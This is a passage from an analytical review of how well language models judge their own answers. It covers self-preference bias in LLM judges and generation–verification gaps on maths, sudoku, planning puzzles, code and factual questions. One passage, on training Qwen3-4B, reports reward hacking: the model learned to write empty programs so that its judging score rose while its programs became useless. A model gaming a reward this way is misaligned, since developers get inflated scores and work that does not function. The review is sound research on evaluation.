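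The term (1 − w)f is the credit a judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and w(1 − t) is the credit it withholds when they are better. A judge that chooses at random has f = t = 0.5, so its score is 0.5 − w. If the smallest Qwen model wrote the better answer in 8 percent of pairs, guessing alone would give it a DBG score of 42 points, almost exactly the reported figure. A strong model that guessed would get a negative score, because its w would be above 0.5.

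The gold judges can also be wrong. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time. More seriously, they may share the preferences of the model they are supposed to check.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people and 15 models chose among four responses to a moral dilemma, including two alternatives that either GPT-5 or a person had added. GPT-5 chose one of the added alternatives 45.1 percent of the time if a person had written them and 90.2 percent if GPT-5 had. The average for all 15 models also doubled, from 41.0 to 82.0 percent, so GPT-5's increase is not clear evidence of self-preference. The human rate barely changed, from 60.4 to 62.2 percent.

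The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. But if models do share a preference for GPT-5's writing, a panel of models would have it too, and the DBG score wouldn't detect it.

### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge with itself. They take questions that the judge answered wrongly and measure how often it picks its wrong answer over a correct one. They then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the correct answer the same, and measure again. If several models gave wrong answers, the researchers average the results. The second rate is the Evaluator Quality Baseline, and only the amount by which the first rate exceeds it counts as self-preference.

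For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54.1 percent of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers 34.1 percent, so

excess = 54.1 − 34.1 = 20.0 points.

This result comes from 20 examples. The judge wrongly picked its own answer in about 11 of them and would have picked another wrong answer in about 7. About 4 of the 11 mistakes therefore count as self-preference, and the rest are ordinary misjudgement. Without the self-preference mistakes, the judge would have rejected 65.9 percent of these wrong answers instead of 45.9 percent. This 20-point correction is rough because there are so few examples. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 30 points.

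The starting rate of 54.1 percent is well below the 86 percent that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for the same model. Different ways of calculating the rate may explain part of the gap. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities, while the earlier experiment counted verdicts and gave each opposing model equal weight.

The table shows how much the correction varies. The rates for other models' answers are the published rate for the judge's own answers minus the published excess. On AlpacaEval and XSUM, an answer counts as wrong if the gold judges preferred the opposing answer.

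| Judge and questions | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
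| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model, which had the very high DBG score, shows no self-preference here. It picks each kind of wrong answer about half the time, as it would if it were guessing.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with 16 models, nine datasets and over 37,000 comparisons. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured before. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant, and 44 percent showed no bias or a negative one.

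The results include large positive and negative differences, so the remaining 10.4 percent doesn't mean that every judge has a small bias. The baseline removed almost 99 percent of the measured self-preference on MATH500, but 79 percent on AlpacaEval and 68 percent on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, 7 of 11 models still had a significant bias. Nearly all of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

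A very high raw rate may contain little self-preference. When Mistral-7B had the correct answer to a MATH500 problem and Qwen2.5-72B had a wrong one, Qwen gave its own answer a probability of 99.6 percent, but this was only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Mistral-7B is much weaker, so there were probably very few problems that it got right and Qwen got wrong.

The baseline is only fair if the replacement is about as bad as the judge's own answer. This may not hold for GPT-4 on XSUM, because the replacement summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though both lost to the same opposing summary. A negative excess could then come from sound judgement. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and report that judges and their replacements won at similar rates overall, with a correlation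 of 0.85, but this doesn't guarantee a fair match on each dataset.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as almost equally good. They count how often a judge picks its own answer regardless of which answer is shown first, then subtract how often it picks a preselected answer when neither answer is its own. For 20 models, the difference ranged from +30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

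This baseline probably removes less than the paper claims. Since either answer in a pair can be the preselected one, the baseline should be about half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently, whatever its preferences. A judge that writes long answers and prefers long answers will therefore still appear to favour its own answers.

### Why a model might favour its own text

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5 percent accuracy. The researchers then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90 percent. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

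The training itself could have created the link between self-recognition and self-preference. A model trained to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. As a control, the team trained models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length and vowel count. These models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, which the team takes as evidence that fine-tuning had not distorted the result. But the same pattern could appear if training changed how decisively the models answered both questions. The team accepts that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference.

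Familiarity is a simpler explanation for self-preference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the model had written it. If judges favour their own text because it is predictable to them, they should also favour text from similar models.

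A judge that solves the problem again may also repeat its own mistake, and would then accept that mistake no matter who wrote the answer. The Evaluator Quality Baseline can count this as self-preference if the replacement answer contains a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only replacements with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed near 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Repeating the same wrong final answer therefore can't explain all the remaining bias in these three models, although the reasoning behind the answers may still have differed.

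Telling a model who wrote each answer may also cause self-preference. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labelled as their own. The researchers found no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied how self- and other-labels affect judges. They used ten models, most of them from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no new text, so a judge could not recognise its own writing style. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified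 which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This figure excludes two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. With all ten, the estimate was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between judges. The effect did differ considerably, so an average near zero doesn't rule out bias in individual judges.

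The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was their own or another language model's. Ratings were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Six both raised their ratings for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

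In another test, the models rated research proposals from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall rating by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility rating by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues argue from their results that familiarity is not an important cause here, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This tests the perplexity explanation only indirectly. All the models chose from the same sentences, and the judges saw each selection in random order, so a model's own selection may have been no easier for it to predict than another model's.

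### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to leave out the author's name and avoid phrases like "your answer". This removes the effect of labels but not that of recognisable or familiar text.

Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style to make the text less recognisable. When the style was meant to be attractive, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. They report that rewriting hardly changed the content. But if rewriting made the weaker model's answers look better, the gold judges would have picked them more often, and the DBG score would have fallen even for a judge that chose at random.

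Roytburg and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which Mahbub and Feng disguised authorship with synonyms and paraphrases. On the experiment's reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B picked their own wrong answers 30.0 and 33.5 percent of the time. Both picked other models' wrong answers more often, by 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points. These judges showed no self-preference to begin with, so if disguising the author lowers the rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answers, reduced self-preference may not be the cause.

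Having judges reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges that reasoned at length were less likely to pick their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues had five judges reason step by step and applied their baseline, the excess fell on MMLU for all five. On MATH500 it rose for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The tests with and without reasoning used very different numbers of wrong answers, so different questions may partly explain these changes.

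Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average. According to their description, however, the original method scored each answer on its own, so part of the improvement may come from comparing the answers directly.

A judge that wrote none of the answers can't favour its own, but it can still favour those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured their own model family or models that behave similarly. The earlier results from Lu and colleagues also suggest this. However, leaving out replacements from the judge's own family barely changed Roytburg and colleagues' results, so the family effect may be small on those tasks.

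A different judge suits someone who wants reliable verdicts, but comparing a model's judging with its generating requires the same model to do both. That model has to judge its own answers and equally good or bad answers by others, all without labels. The comparison must include correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a judge that favours its own answers may also accept more of its correct ones. Correcting for self-preference only on wrong answers would then make the model look like a better judge than it is.

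## Measured gaps in mathematics, puzzles and code

A program can mark the answers to mathematics problems, puzzles and coding tasks, so gaps measured on them don't depend on human raters noticing mistakes. Song and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 21 base models on GSM8K. When the models reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict on their own answers, 20 had a positive generation–verification gap, between 0.2 and 4.1 points. The exception was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, at −0.02 points.

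### Model size

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves on GSM8K or MATH, and give Llama-2 7B and the half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 as examples. Their GSM8K figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two models each had a positive gap in seven of the eight settings tested, reaching 4.6 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and 2.3 for Llama-2 7B. These larger gaps came from scoring answers by the probability of the word "Correct". When the two models wrote out a justification first, they gained less than one point. So very small models may have some information about which answers are right but be unable to use it in a written judgement. The MATH results are harder to check because they appear only as graphs.

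The next table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K. The models reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 8.

| Parameters | Answer accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | +0.95 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | +2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | +1.84 | 5.5% |
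| 14 billion | 63.9% | +1.69 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | +1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | +2.47 | 15.0% |

The absolute gap barely changes from 4 billion parameters upwards, while the relative gap roughly doubles. Larger models make fewer mistakes, and filtering removes a larger share of them. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pre-training compute, and they conjecture that it is proportional to the logarithm of compute. The table shows a dip at 7 billion parameters, so the rise is not quite steady, but the overall trend is clear. Dividing each gap by the model's error rate gives a similar rise, from 1.4 percent at 1.8 billion parameters to 9.7 percent at 72 billion, so the trend doesn't depend on how the paper averages over questions.

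The trend depends on how the researchers ask for the judgement, since filtering by the probability of "Correct" worsened the answers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. It also depends on the models' later training. The chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 didn't show the trend. The chat versions of Llama-2 did, but there are only three of them. Since nearly all models that people use have had later training, the trend is a poor guide to how well a new model will judge its own work.

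### Repeated self-training

Song and colleagues also trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own filtered GSM8K answers over repeated rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four models. On MATH it took about four rounds. When they filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by the probability of "Correct", the gap was nearly gone after one round.

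A gap can vanish like this even if the judge stays just as good. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and each round of training makes the model reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. The odds of a correct answer then triple every round, so the model's accuracy on a question it gets right half the time rises to 75, 90 and then 96 percent. Now suppose the judge's two rates are reversed on one question in five. On those questions, accuracy falls from 50 percent to 25, 10 and then 4 percent. Average accuracy across all questions rises from 50 percent to 65, 74 and 78, while the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9 and then 4. The average levels off at 80 percent because the model ends up wrong on the questions where the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

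The model has also lost some correct answers. In the invented example, ten attempts at a question almost always included a correct one at the start. After three rounds, they do for only about 86 percent of questions. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. With training, the chance of at least one correct answer rose when they drew a few samples per question but fell when they drew many. The many-sample chance didn't fall when they replaced the model's verdicts with the answer key. It did fall when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter one, as expected if even a better judge accepts some popular wrong answers.

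Davidson and colleagues mention a theoretical account of this process by Huang and colleagues, who call it "sharpening". In this account, repeated self-improvement makes generation and verification converge. A gap near zero can therefore mean that a model has already improved as much as its own judgements allow. This differs from the case of Qwen-1.5 0.5B, whose judgements were almost no help to begin with.

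Accuracy after training is a misleading measure of the gap. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved in the first round by more than the gap could account for. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning to put their final answers in the format that the marking program required.

Training a model to judge can also change how well it generates. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce solutions with models trained only to judge their own solutions. It reports that Qwen2.5-3B answered 65.6 percent of MATH500 problems correctly after training in judging, 6.0 points more than after training in generating. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, the advantage was 4.7 points. If training in one task improves the other this much, both abilities could change while the gap between them stays the same.

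### Small sudoku puzzles

Sudoku should favour the judge more than school mathematics does. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one solution. To check a full grid, the judge must look for repeated digits in four rows, four columns and four boxes, and confirm that the original digits are still in place. The models reasoned in writing both when solving and when checking.

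Almost none of the smaller models benefited. For base models with up to 32 billion parameters, the gaps ranged from −1.1 to +0.6 points. These are the results for the largest base model in each family:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Gap (points) | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | +16.99 | 25.81% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68% | +5.50 | 7.18% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02% | +1.23 | 3.25% |
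| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.48% | −1.75 | 2.73% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63% | −0.84 | 0.79% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.86% | −0.86 | 0.00% |

Song and colleagues correctly say that only the largest models gain accuracy, but half of the models in the table lost accuracy, and Llama-2 70B's filter apparently left no correct grids. Large size seems necessary for a gain here, but not sufficient.

Filtering almost tripled Qwen-2 72B's accuracy on sudoku and multiplied its odds of a correct grid by about 3.6. On GSM8K, the model started at 81.7 percent and gained 2.5 points from filtering by its own yes-or-no verdicts, which multiplied the odds by only 1.2. It therefore seems to judge sudoku better than GSM8K. The GSM8K figure somewhat understates the model's judging ability, because it probably gets many of those questions right every time and filtering can't change those results.

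The small models had near-zero gaps even though their attempts included correct grids. Qwen-2 1.5B was right 0.62 percent of the time. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 128 attempts would include a correct grid for over half of them, and a perfect judge would have found it. The puzzles differ in difficulty, so the true share is lower, but a program that checks twelve groups of digits would still have easily beaten the model's judgement.

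Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training text includes people checking mathematics but rarely anyone checking a sudoku. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) fits this explanation. Its models have between 1 and 16 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Qwen-2 7B, but they were trained specifically to solve and check sudoku and multiplication problems. Checking their own steps made all but the 1-million-parameter models more accurate, so a network trained to check sudoku doesn't need billions of parameters to do it. However, these small models can do little else, whereas Qwen-2 7B had to work out the procedure from a prompt.

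### Planning puzzles and the dispute over self-verification

In 2023, several groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them and trying again. Shinn and colleagues described self-reflection as extremely useful for learning complex tasks within a few attempts. The usual reason for expecting such improvement is that checking an answer takes less computation than solving the problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) question this reasoning in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They think language models work largely by approximate retrieval from their training data, in which case the computational difficulty of a task should matter little.

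GPT-4 was tested on 100 problems from each of four puzzles. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it has to find a series of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces the usual names with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for one of the actions.

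GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If it approved the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise, it received all its earlier attempts and criticisms and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. A comparison run used the same loop with a program as the judge, which reported only whether the solution was right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, followed by GPT-4's rates as a judge.

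| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 79 | 90 | 84 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 4 | 93 | 49 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 85 | 81 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 99 | 51 |

Judging its own work made GPT-4 worse on three of the puzzles, although the drops on the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld amount to two and four problems. The drop on graph colouring is too large to be chance. There, GPT-4 rejected nearly every colouring, right or wrong, so it kept replacing good solutions until time ran out. Stechly and colleagues report a judging accuracy of 72.4 percent on this puzzle, which sounds respectable, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.4. (Their figure for Blocksworld, 71.8 percent, doesn't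 match their own error counts, which give 82.4.)

A loop in which the model revises rejected answers is a harsher test than the generation–verification gap. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering answers with it leaves accuracy unchanged, but in the loop each mistaken rejection pushes the model to replace a correct answer. The loop also tests whether the model can use criticism, so a bad result may not be due to the judge alone.

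However, the rates in the table may overstate how well GPT-4 judges answers. If 5 percent of first answers to the Game of 24 are correct and GPT-4 judges them at those rates, about 29 percent of the answers it accepts should be correct. The loop should have kept about four of the five correct first answers and added more in later rounds, but it solved only three problems. Stechly and colleagues measured the rates on a separate set of 4,100 proposed solutions, and GPT-4 may have judged its own proposals less accurately. With so few correct answers, some of the shortfall could also be luck.

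The two versions of Blocksworld provide the best evidence for the retrieval argument. Checking a plan takes the same logic in both, but GPT-4's balanced accuracy fell from 83 percent to 51 percent when the names changed. A judge that only followed the rules would be equally accurate on both. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 also sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 and then marked it as wrong.

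Still, the results don't show that language models are generally no better at checking than at solving. GPT-4 could tell right from wrong solutions quite well on two of the four puzzles, and on Blocksworld, using its own verdicts gave most of the improvement that a perfect judge gave. The results are stronger evidence against the optimists' broad claim, which implies that self-checking should also have helped on graph colouring, where a program can easily check a solution.

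Stechly and colleagues also tested how much the criticism itself helped. They asked GPT-4 each question 15 times without feedback and had the program pick out a correct answer if there was one. This solved 28, 40, 68 and 9 percent of the problems in the four puzzles, about as many as the loop in which the program reported only right or wrong. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a reliable judge. Their summary does not mention an exception in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60 percent of the problems when the program reported only right or wrong and 87 percent when it also named the first faulty move.

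These experiments used only GPT-4, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with reasoning models. One would be worthwhile because these models write at length before answering, so they could check a colouring edge by edge.

### Reasoning models in mathematics

Newer measurements in mathematics and logic don't all agree. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain when reasoning models filtered their own answers, and they advise developers against using a strong reasoning model as its own judge.

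In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems, and human annotators marked each step as right or wrong. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The paper takes this as a sign that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

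Subtracting generation accuracy from judging accuracy overstates the judge's ability when most steps are wrong. The result is therefore more convincing for solutions whose steps are mostly correct, because a positive gap there requires the judge to be right more often than one that approves every step.

The two findings are compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured what a user would gain from filtering, while *Hard2Verify* measured how well the verdicts match those of experts. A model could notice a fair number of bad steps in its solutions to very hard problems and still gain little from filtering, for instance if nearly all its solutions to a problem contain a bad step.

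### Judging programs

For code, the ground truth is usually a set of tests that the judge doesn't see. Programs that crash at once are easy to reject, so Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, concentrated on wrong programs that look plausible, which they call counterfeits. A model wrote each counterfeit under normal conditions, and each one passes a weak check, such as a tenth of the tests. In one example, the program should report whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The counterfeit compares each string with itself, so it reports a match for every list that isn't empty.

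For each problem, the researchers collected five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 classified about 60 percent of programs correctly on two of the datasets, and their mistakes were mostly counterfeits they accepted as correct. GPT-4 classified about 80 percent correctly and had no such bias.

A second test suggests why the weaker models were so easily fooled. Gu and colleagues showed the models a program and an input, without saying what the program was for, and asked for the output. When a counterfeit gave a wrong output, models other than GPT-4 often predicted the output of a correct program instead, apparently because they had guessed the program's purpose. In one example, GPT-3.5 did better at writing a program than at judging one. It approved a program that was supposed to match brackets but only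 counted them, even though its own version correctly required each closing bracket to come after its opening one.

The models were no better at spotting counterfeits on problems they could solve easily than on harder ones. They also usually couldn't fix them. When told only that a program was wrong, a model was generally less likely to repair it than to write a correct program from scratch.

Newer reasoning models judge code much better than most of these, even when the mistakes come from models that are better at programming. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected programs that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They paired one program that passed every test with one that failed, and asked 26 judges which was right, showing each pair in both orders. As before, random guessing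 would score 50 percent.

To put the scores on a common scale, the last column of the table shows the best-of-2 gain that each score would produce if half the programs were correct. A perfect judge would gain 25 points.

| Judge | Programs judged | Score | Best-of-2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, GPT-3.5 | Counterfeits and correct programs (Gu and colleagues) | about 60% | about 5 points |
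| GPT-4 | The same | about 80% | about 15 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pairs by seven models (*CodeJudgeBench*) | 58.3% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | The same | 71.2% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | The same | 82.0% | 16.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | Pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 10.0 points |

The scores in the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the programs differ. Within *CodeJudgeBench*, though, training in reasoning matters more than size. Qwen3-8B beat the 57.4 percent scored by a non-reasoning model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained specifically as a judge.

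Some of this may reflect skill at solving the problem, because most judges had instructions to write their own solution first and compare the candidates with it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues don't report how often each judge solved the same problems itself, so the benchmark can't separate this skill from the ability to find faults.

On "hard" pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.2 percent and most of the other judges scored below 50. The researchers defined a pair as hard if few of the leading judges got it right, so low scores from those judges follow from the definition.

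The judges' verdicts also depend on how the programs are presented. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. When the judges instead scored each program separately from 1 to 5, they gave both programs the same score in about half the pairs. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored the right program higher in 46 percent of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7 percent, and the rest were ties. Counting each tie as half correct, its accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 77 percent when it saw both programs together. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies and likewise describes code judges as promising but fragile.

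### Choosing among a model's own programs

*CodeJudgeBench* includes a test of whether a model can pick the best of its own attempts, with five programs per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.5 percent when judging its own programs. The test counts a success only if a correct program beats every wrong one it meets, which a guessing judge would manage against four wrong programs about 6 percent of the time. A randomly chosen program would be correct about 63 percent of the time on the same problems, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the model's score, which is therefore little guide to how much a developer would gain by having the model choose.

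In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a model gains by choosing among its own programs. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote 16 programs for each of 131 competition problems and then compared them in pairs, up to 48 times per problem. On hard problems, a single program was correct 40.2 percent of the time and the program chosen through these comparisons was correct 63.9 percent of the time. That is a gain of 23.7 points, compared with 15.4 on medium problems. On easy problems, 99.3 percent of single programs were already correct, which left almost no room for improvement. The hard group can't contain more than a few dozen problems, so the exact gain is uncertain, but one this large is unlikely to be noise.

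They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. The model wrote eight candidate fixes for each issue and judged them using only the issue description and the proposed changes, without running anything. Taking the first fix resolved 26.3 percent of the issues. Choosing the fix with the highest individual score resolved 28.3 percent, or six more issues than taking the first fix. Choosing by comparing fixes resolved 33.3 percent, or 21 more issues than taking the first fix.

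This may help to explain why Lu and colleagues found so little. They had reasoning models accept or reject answers one at a time, and Singh and colleagues also got their weakest results when answers were judged individually. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the judge gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score of 10, and the one it picked was too slow for large inputs. In another, the only correct program got an 8 when scored alone, while a wrong one got a 10, but the correct program won its direct comparisons. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the judging method is probably only part of the explanation. Many of the gains that Singh and colleagues highlight, such as 7.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B on the problem set CodeContests, are measured against individual scoring, so they don't show how much better the chosen program is than a single attempt.

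Singh and colleagues then trained one model, Qwen3-4B, to both write programs and compare them. With the same number of training attempts, it scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher at writing correct programs on three test sets than a version trained only to write. The researchers had to avoid rewarding the model for correctly judging pairs of wrong programs, because it can then start to write empty programs, which are easy to reject. Its judging score rises while its programs become useless, so anyone who tracks the gap during training should also watch the generation score.

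Models can be worse at judging tests than at judging programs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) had models judge test cases, which pair an input with the expected output. QwQ-32B was right about up to 90 percent of the official test cases, but these were all correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent. On test cases the models had written themselves, most errors came from accepting wrong ones.

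All the judges of programs so far could only read the code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) keeps this restriction and asks the model for a one-word verdict on its own program. This suits a study of what a model can tell without further work, but programmers normally run code before they approve it. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge can write and run its own tests. It submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it can, an input on which the program fails. An external program then checks that input against a reference solution. A valid failing input proves the program wrong even if the official tests missed the bug, so this design can also correct mistakes in the ground truth. However, a judge that finds no failing input hasn't shown that the program is correct.

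## Measured gaps in factual questions

A model can check a program by tracing what it does, but it has to remember the score of a 2013 basketball game because it can't work it out. Song and colleagues therefore expected judging to add little on factual questions. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.45 percent of them correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added at most 0.28 points. Across all 21 models, the generation–verification gap ranged from −2.31 to +0.79 points. Song and colleagues concluded that verifying a fact is about as hard as producing it.

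Davidson and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in May 2026. They found that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, and that the ability to verify lasts longer.

### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders can rarely tell how often a real fact appears in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues got around this by inventing 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned models on ten differently worded statements of each fact. They then tested generation by asking what cures the disease, and verification by asking whether Hoibalbali does. The fine-tuning text contained only statements, so it gave the models no practice with either kind of question.

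The experiment used a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The team scored verification by balanced accuracy. It asked both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to counteract the models' tendency to say yes.

In the first phase, the models learned the facts. All eight improved at verifying facts before they improved at generating them, and each went through a period when it verified facts well above chance but could produce almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, sooner in the larger models, but it never closed in the small Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, fell steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

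In the second phase, the team continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts. Their accuracy at verifying those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

In the third phase, the team rewrote the original statements with a new answer and trained the models on those. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong. Much real news also leaves this out. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may never mention that the previous one has left.

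The order of learning is convincing because it recurs in eight models and in nearly every area, but the wrong statements may have been too easy to reject. The only wrong statements the appendix describes pair an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. A model can reject this without knowing what Hoibalbali cures. It can also accept the true statement because the two invented names appeared together in training. The third phase fits this explanation, since the models accepted both the old and the new pair of names, and the names in each pair had appeared together.

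A harder test would offer another of the invented drugs in the training text as the cure for Axzazari disease. The team avoided such questions because it thinks they have no well-defined answer. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the models had learned which drug cures the disease or only that the two names belong together.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

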